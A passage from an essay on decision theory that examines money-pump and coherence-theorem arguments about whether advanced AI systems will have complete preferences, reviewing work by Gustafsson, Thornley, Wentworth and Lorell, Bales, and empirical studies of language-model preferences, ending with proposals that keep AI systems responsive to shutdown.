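Yudkowsky's conclusion is easier to defend than his example. The player who leaves the switch alone has a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. He would have preferred to pay a penny to move the switch to B and keep it there, for a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. In that sense he follows a dominated plan, though he has lost no money. Gustafsson also has a money pump that makes such a player pay at the outset and uses only the player's strict preferences. An agent could still avoid this by keeping to a plan, as Machina and McClennen had argued in the 1980s, but Yudkowsky does not discuss that possibility.

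Yudkowsky discusses someone who says that she values the feeling of certainty itself. He accepts that she may care about this, but claims that it does not fit the expected utility formalism. Gustafsson's definition of a final outcome suggests that it can fit. If an outcome describes everything the agent cares about, it can include a minute of calm before the draw, so winning after a calm minute differs from winning after an anxious one. Yudkowsky's practical reply is more persuasive. When several million dollars are at stake, a minute of calm is probably not worth what she gives up for it.

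At the end of his post, Armstrong grants that an agent that violates Independence can foresee the trader's scheme and adjust its behaviour, so that it acts as if it satisfied the axiom in those situations.

### Agents that leave options unranked

Omohundro said in his talk that Aumann and others extended the expected utility theorem in the early 1960s. He may have been thinking of a well-known paper on subjective probability that Aumann wrote with Frank Anscombe. But Aumann's solo paper of 1962 dropped the Completeness axiom. So one of the theorists Omohundro credited had already published an exception to the claim that every agent must maximise a single utility function.

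A case in Yudkowsky's essay shows why agents with incomplete preferences need separate treatment. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She swaps 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, and then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with. Yudkowsky correctly concludes that no consistent rate of exchange fits her trades. If she has a preferential gap between apples and oranges, each trade may be permissible for her, but none is required. Her loss shows that she traded badly, and someone with the same preferences could have avoided it.

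Suppose Alice thinks an orange is worth at least 2 apples and at most 4, and can't be more precise. In Wentworth's model she is a committee in which one member uses the low rate and another uses the high one. She buys an orange only for fewer than 2 apples and sells one only for more than 4. She therefore refuses to start the losing sequence, because it requires her to buy oranges at 4 apples each. Someone who trades in a circle can't exploit her, just as they couldn't exploit a currency dealer whose buying price is lower than her selling price.

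Wentworth was right that the committee's rule protects the agent from money pumps, but economists had said so before him. The rule is the same as Bewley's inertia rule, and Mandler had shown that an agent can follow it without ending up worse off.

However, the rule can make Alice miss a certain gain. For example, a trader offers to sell her 2 oranges for 5 apples and then to buy them back for 7. The member with the low rate vetoes the purchase, and the member with the high rate would veto the sale, so Alice misses a gain of 2 apples. If she compared whole plans, she would accept both offers, because 2 extra apples are an improvement at either rate. The committee's rule is one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. Maximality and Levi's E-admissibility are others, and neither gives every member a veto.

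In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell used missed gains of this kind against the committee. They argued that its members would do better to agree in advance to let some trades through at random, and that such agreements would tend to complete the committee's preferences. Whether this helps depends on which offers are likely. Suppose our chooser has to pick law or the clarinet without looking ahead. A trader will later offer either improved law to someone who picked the clarinet or an improved clarinet contract to someone who picked law, and the two are equally likely. If she picks law with probability p, her chance of passing up an improved version of the option she did not pick is ½p + ½(1 − p). This is one half whatever p is, so deciding in advance to favour either option would not lower it. She would gain by deciding in advance only if she thought one kind of offer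 was more likely.

### How the literature arrived

In February 2023, *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) connected the two discussions by using Gustafsson's book to criticise the AI writers. Thornley defined a coherence theorem as a theorem stating that an agent is liable to follow dominated plans unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He examined the theorems that AI writers had cited and found that none met this definition.

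Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tries to derive the expected utility theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks Completeness and so confuses a lack of cycles with Transitivity. Omohundro also overlooks Continuity, and his argument about uncertain outcomes simplifies a 1987 paper in which Green assumed every axiom except Independence. Thornley argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

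Several commenters objected to the title. One said the same method would prove that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can meet a certain list of conditions, but it also has assumptions that people can reject. Others preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem connects some way of not defeating one's own aims with some kind of consistency. Many theorems meet that definition. Another commenter said that a plain-English summary can never list all of a theorem's assumptions.

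Thornley answered that people may use the name as they like, as long as the theorem still supports the conclusion that advanced agents will look like expected-utility maximisers. A theorem that assumes Completeness cannot show that such agents will have complete preferences. His argument is the stronger one. Leaving a technical condition out of a summary does little harm, but Aumann had singled out Completeness as the most questionable of the axioms.

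Another reply was that the complete class theorem is enough once money pumps establish its assumptions. The commenter proposed to derive Transitivity from the usual pump against cycles. For Completeness, the commenter proposed swapping unranked goods in whichever direction would complete a pump, since an agent with no preference would not object. Thornley replied that the first pump rules out only cycles, and that an agent may decline the swaps in the second. Decision theorists would recognise the second as a non-forcing pump. The extended complete class argument would have been a stronger reply, because it does not require the agent to accept these swaps. However, it would support a conclusion only about how an undominated policy looks from outside, not about the agent's preferences.

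The last main objection was that agents with incomplete preferences seem impractical. Critics asked for an example of a powerful and useful system with gaps in its preferences that did not look foolish. One of them compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley pointed out that a rock is a poor example of incompleteness, since we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a soured version of A and cannot rank either against B. He accepted that an agent with only one such gap hardly differs from an expected-utility maximiser, but added that an agent may have many gaps and still avoid dominated plans. This establishes that such agents are possible, but leaves open whether anyone would find them useful.

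Thornley also suspected that without Completeness, money-pump arguments do not establish any of the other three axioms. He is right about the full axioms as Gustafsson defends them, but Gustafsson's money pumps against strict cycles and reversals of the kind Allais described do not use Completeness.

### Where there was no consensus to overlook

Some of these points were settled before writers on AI took up the subject. Nobody familiar with representation theorems thought they proved anything about losses, and philosophers had long known that an agent with foresight can avoid the simplest money pump.

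On other points, decision theorists disagreed. Savage and Aumann had taken opposite sides on Completeness by 1962, and in the 1980s Hammond and McClennen disagreed over whether past choices can bear on present ones. A forum writer who took Completeness for granted was taking one side in an open dispute, usually without saying so.

Gustafsson published the most developed argument that rationality requires complete preferences, his forcing money pump, in 2022, so neither Omohundro in 2007 nor Yudkowsky in 2017 could have relied on it. Someone who accepts its premises, including the disputed claim that past options never matter, can agree with the AI writers' conclusion and also agree with Thornley that the theorems those writers cited do not show it.

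## From rules of rationality to predictions about AI systems

Someone could accept every premise of Gustafsson's argument and still have no reason to expect an AI system to have complete preferences. His conclusion is about what a rational agent's preferences must be like. The AI writers wanted to know what advanced systems will be like, and a system can be very capable without being perfectly rational.

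Gustafsson does not try to show that exploitable preferences are likely to cause harm, and his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability means he doesn't need to. A forecast cannot rely on merely possible situations, because an exploitative trade that is never offered loses an agent no money and gives it no reason to change its preferences.

### What a prediction needs

To get from the money pump to a forecast, we need three further claims:

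1. The system often meets sequences of choices in which its preferential gaps lead to losses.
2. Training, designers, competition or the system itself responds to those losses by changing how it chooses.
3. The change gives it complete preferences, and not just a habit of keeping to plans or of avoiding such sequences.

These are all empirical claims, and no representation theorem bears on them. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined the first two as part of a careful reconstruction of the AI writers' case. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems whose cognitive abilities are at least roughly comparable to ours. He gives the argument these premises:

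- Exploitability: for each of the four axioms, some series of trades leads an agent that violates it to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI will behave as if it maximises expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

Exploitability and Avoidance imply that AGI will satisfy the axioms, and a representation theorem then implies that it will behave as if it maximises expected utility. If Informativeness is also true, this conclusion is useful. Bales rejects all three premises as stated, but thinks weaker versions may be true.

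### Which axioms have a money pump

Exploitability fails because an agent that violates Continuity is almost certain, but not guaranteed, to lose, as Gustafsson had also found. Bales doubts the possible reply that AGI will avoid even almost certain losses. A system designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and so accept a fixed loss to avoid any chance of it. Such a system would not necessarily give £100 to a swindler who promised it infinite value, because it would consider whether he was lying and whether the money could do more good elsewhere.

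He suggests that a defender of the argument could drop Continuity and use a less restrictive model of AGI, or keep the axiom as a simplifying assumption. The less restrictive model might be too permissive to predict much.

Bales discusses Completeness only in a footnote. He mentions Thornley's view that no exploitability argument for it works in the case of AGI, but suspects, without arguing the point, that one does work if the aim is to model behaviour. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which makes Completeness easier to defend. But if our chooser refuses anything worse than an option she has turned down, an observer still needs to know her history to predict what she will choose.

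### Whether capable systems avoid exploitation

The case for Avoidance is that people will work hard to make AGI competent. Developers will keep the most capable systems and discard the rest, and AI will help to improve later systems. This work should remove exploitability if it makes systems less competent.

Bales first offers some evidence against this that he calls "handwavey". Company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are transitive. A board made up of Alice, Bob and Carol has such a cycle if Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Presumably the cycles do little harm in practice, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. There is also some evidence that humans violate the axioms in ways that many other animals do not.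 A more intelligent agent notices more differences between outcomes, and the larger, more detailed set of preferences that results may be harder to keep consistent.

His main argument compares costs and benefits. A flaw in an agent's preferences matters only if someone is likely to take advantage of it. That person would have to know about the flaw, want to exploit it, and be able to supply the goods. Even an agent that satisfied every axiom would remain open to fraud, threats and traders who understood the market better. (Omohundro's traveller loses petrol without any exploiter. Bales allows for such cases, but thinks they justify only a limited immunity.)

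The drawbacks of making a system consistent are more substantial. Work spent on consistency could instead improve the system's knowledge of finance, for example. Maximising expected utility over finely described outcomes can also require an intractable amount of computation, although a system might approximate it. And if an AGI with cyclic preferences designs its own successor, it may not want the successor to be consistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but makes its successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system regards as paying to be worse off.

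This drawback does not arise in the same way for preferential gaps. If our chooser built a successor that ranked careers by only one of her two utility functions, the successor would never, ties aside, choose an option when she preferred another available one. Filling a gap in this way therefore makes her no worse off by her own standards, even if she gains nothing from it.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He concedes that there may still be some pressure towards it, so a system may come to resemble an agent nobody can exploit, especially in situations it faces often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This prediction is much weaker than the original one, and it leaves open how the resemblance would come about.

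### What knowing the formula would tell us

Even if AGI did behave as if it maximised expected utility, we could not predict what it would do from that alone. Bales gives the example of someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We can describe this person as preferring a banana at the first trade, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case their preferences are not cyclic. With enough freedom to choose utilities, we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility.

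Gustafsson rules out such redescriptions with a claim about what it is rational to care about. A forecaster instead needs a claim about what the AI system will care about, and must base it on evidence about how people build and train the system. Bales therefore suggests we might learn more by studying which goals AI systems are likely to have than by asking whether they fit one mathematical formula, though he recommends using several kinds of model together.

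### What a correction would change

Even if losses occur and training responds to them, whether the agent ends up with complete preferences depends partly on what information it can use.

Suppose an agent is trained on the Single-Souring Money Pump, in which a trader offers to swap law for the clarinet and then the clarinet for law with a $1,000 pay cut. At first the agent accepts the first swap with probability p and, if it reaches the second, accepts that with probability q, so it loses $1,000 with probability pq. Training that penalises this loss can succeed by reducing either p or q to zero.

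If the agent sees only the two contracts currently on offer, setting either p or q to zero changes its general ranking. If p is zero, it always chooses law over the clarinet. If q is zero, it always chooses the clarinet over soured law, even if it has never held the full-pay contract. Either way, one of the two gaps disappears, and a utility function with a tie could describe the agent's remaining choices.

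An agent that also sees its past offers has another way to avoid the loss. It can refuse soured law after giving up law at full pay, and continue to take either contract when it meets the same choice on its own. Penalties for the loss do not distinguish this policy from a general preference for the clarinet. Training might still favour the simpler rule, but that would be a fact about how the system learns and not a consequence of the money pump. (Language models generate text from everything that precedes it in their input, so they can in principle use a record of earlier offers.)

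### An agreement that fills the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell offer a more direct argument that gaps will disappear. *Why Not Subagents?* describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they cannot rank anchovy against either.

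John and David can both gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then get one offer, which is pepperoni with probability 3/4 and anchovy with probability 1/4. John could promise not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David could promise not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. The table uses the essay's utilities, which are 3, 2 and 1 for each person's first, second and third choice among these toppings.

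| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 |

If both give up their vetoes, David does worse, because he loses anchovy more often than he gains it. If he instead uses a random draw to give up his veto only one time in three, the chance of anchovy stays the same. The only change is that a one-in-eight chance of mushroom becomes a one-in-eight chance of pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

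Wentworth and Lorell argue that suitable probabilities exist whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third option against either. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. Any gap that remains after a souring fits this description, so the argument covers gaps in Gustafsson's sense. Once the agent has no strongly incomplete preferences, we can treat its remaining unranked options as ties and describe it with a utility function. They conclude that an agent with gaps has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences.

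Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument, not a fully rigorous one, and list several problems with it. Unless John and David expect roughly the same offers, there may be no agreement that looks good to both. More seriously, John and David ignore the future whenever they trade but think about it carefully when they make their agreement, which Wentworth and Lorell call "inconsistent myopia". They reply that this makes sense if an agent that ignores the future is shaped by a designer, evolution or a training process that favors choices that work out well later.

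### Thornley's reply

Thornley objected that the argument covers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, the veto, and proposed another, which he called the Caprice Rule. Like Petersen's rule, it excludes dominated sequences of trades and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, the rule excludes staying with mushroom, so they do not need an agreement to get the improvement.

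The claim that agents will complete their own preferences faces a dilemma. An agent that foresees the trades it will be offered can avoid dominated plans while leaving its preferences incomplete, and one that does not foresee them never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied that such an agent can treat its choice as a lottery. Suppose our chooser has law, worth 10 and 4 on her two utility functions. If she swaps it for the clarinet, worth 4 and 10, she has an even chance of later being offered law with an extra $1,000, worth 11 and 5. If she would accept that offer, swapping gives her a lottery with an expected utility of 7.5 on both functions. She has a preferential gap between this lottery and law, so she may keep law without following a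 dominated plan.

A commenter objected that swapping looks better in hindsight. If the offer came, she would get something she prefers to law, and if it did not, she would have the clarinet, and she does not prefer law to the clarinet. But a general rule of ignoring the cases in which she has a preferential gap leads to cycles, as Francis and Gustafsson showed with their three gambles.

Thornley's reply challenges the idea that an agent with gaps in its preferences must want to remove them. It is less effective against the idea that training might remove them, because training can penalise a missed gain that the agent never noticed. He accepts that a designer who looks ahead might complete the preferences of an agent that does not, and that training might make this hard to avoid. But he says human designers might have good reason to keep the gaps, as his own proposal for shutting AI systems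 down requires. He also concedes that an agent may not resist having its gaps filled, since the new preferences would not lead it to do anything it now disprefers.

Training can produce complete preferences more simply, without a money pump. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every outcome with a single number. If pepperoni scores higher than anchovy, training can teach an agent to choose pepperoni even if nobody offers it a sequence of trades. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give some evidence of how directly developers can shape preferences. They fine-tuned an openly available language model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments then closely matched those targets.

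### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of existing systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order and recorded how often the model chose each option.

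In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A single set of utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. This is good evidence against widespread strict cycles in the models' answers, but models can violate the axioms in other ways.

Mazeika and colleagues used a proxy for completeness, the average confidence with which a model chose between two outcomes. But a model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and show no confidence, while a model with a gap in its preferences might appear fully confident because it always resolved the gap the same way.

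Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reported that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* do not replicate when models can choose indifference. They also gave five models survey questions and varied only the presentation, for example by reversing the order of the possible answers. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in human answers. An indifference option makes it harder to mistake a forced answer for a preference, but a model with a preferential gap, which neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, still has no accurate answer to choose.

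Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" in yet another sense, to mean the probability that a model's answer is one of the labels on the menu. A model that always replies "A" or "B" therefore scores perfectly, whether or not it has gaps in its preferences. The twelve models in their study ranked investments almost perfectly transitively. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when the option was moved to a different position or when a third, plainly worse investment was added. Maximality gives no reason to expect the added investment to have an effect, because adding an option that is worse than one already available does not change which of the original options an agent may choose.

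A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may also have little influence on what it does outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted their remaining choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. Blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly only 51 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging the models to do well produced the better work 77 per cent of the time. Predicting how an AI system will trade or plan therefore requires evidence from those activities as well as from its answers to comparisons.

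### What forced choices can show about gaps

Small changes to the options can provide evidence of a gap even when every choice is forced. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model that gives each outcome a normally distributed utility, with mean μ and variance σ². If the utilities vary independently, the probability of choosing X over Y is

Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

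Suppose someone picks law and the clarinet equally often. When we add $1,000 to either career, she picks the improved version over the original 98 per cent of the time. If the extra money raises the mean by the same amount in both careers and doesn't change the variance, the formula implies that she will also pick improved law over the original clarinet career 98 per cent of the time. But if she has a gap between the careers, she might still pick each about half the time. The formula would then fail, though we could miss the failure if its average accuracy across many unrelated outcomes were high.

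Even that failure would not prove that she has a gap. Perhaps her enthusiasm for law varies greatly from day to day, but on any given day she finds law with another $1,000 slightly better than law without it. She would then always prefer law with the extra money to law alone, while her choice between law with the extra money and the clarinet would depend mostly on the day. Her preferences could still be complete on each day. The formula leaves out this possibility because it assumes that the utility of each outcome varies independently.

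Allowing a model to answer that it cannot rank two options would help, but its answer might be unreliable. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) found in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* that models often give a definite ranking even when the preferences described to them do not determine one.

### Incomplete preferences as part of a safe design

Forced choices also matter because developers use them to train AI systems. People pick the better of two answers from a language model, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores the language model's outputs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forcing a choice misrepresents people who find the two answers incomparable.

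Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which a robot tries to serve a human but has to learn what she wants from her choices. If she is fully rational, the robot always leaves her in control. If she sometimes makes mistakes, it reliably does so only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what she wants. If she finds two options incomparable but has to pick one, she may pick differently on another occasion, and a robot that assumes her preferences are complete will treat the reversal as a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a model of her preferences that allows for incomparability.

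The incomplete preferences in this argument are the human's, whereas Thornley proposes giving incomplete preferences to the AI system itself. For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues give obedience to a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the system's other tasks, so that no amount of success at those tasks could justify ignoring it. This violates the expected utility axiom of Continuity rather than Completeness. It is a recommendation to designers, not a forecast, but it concerns the axiom for which Bales found no exploitability argument.
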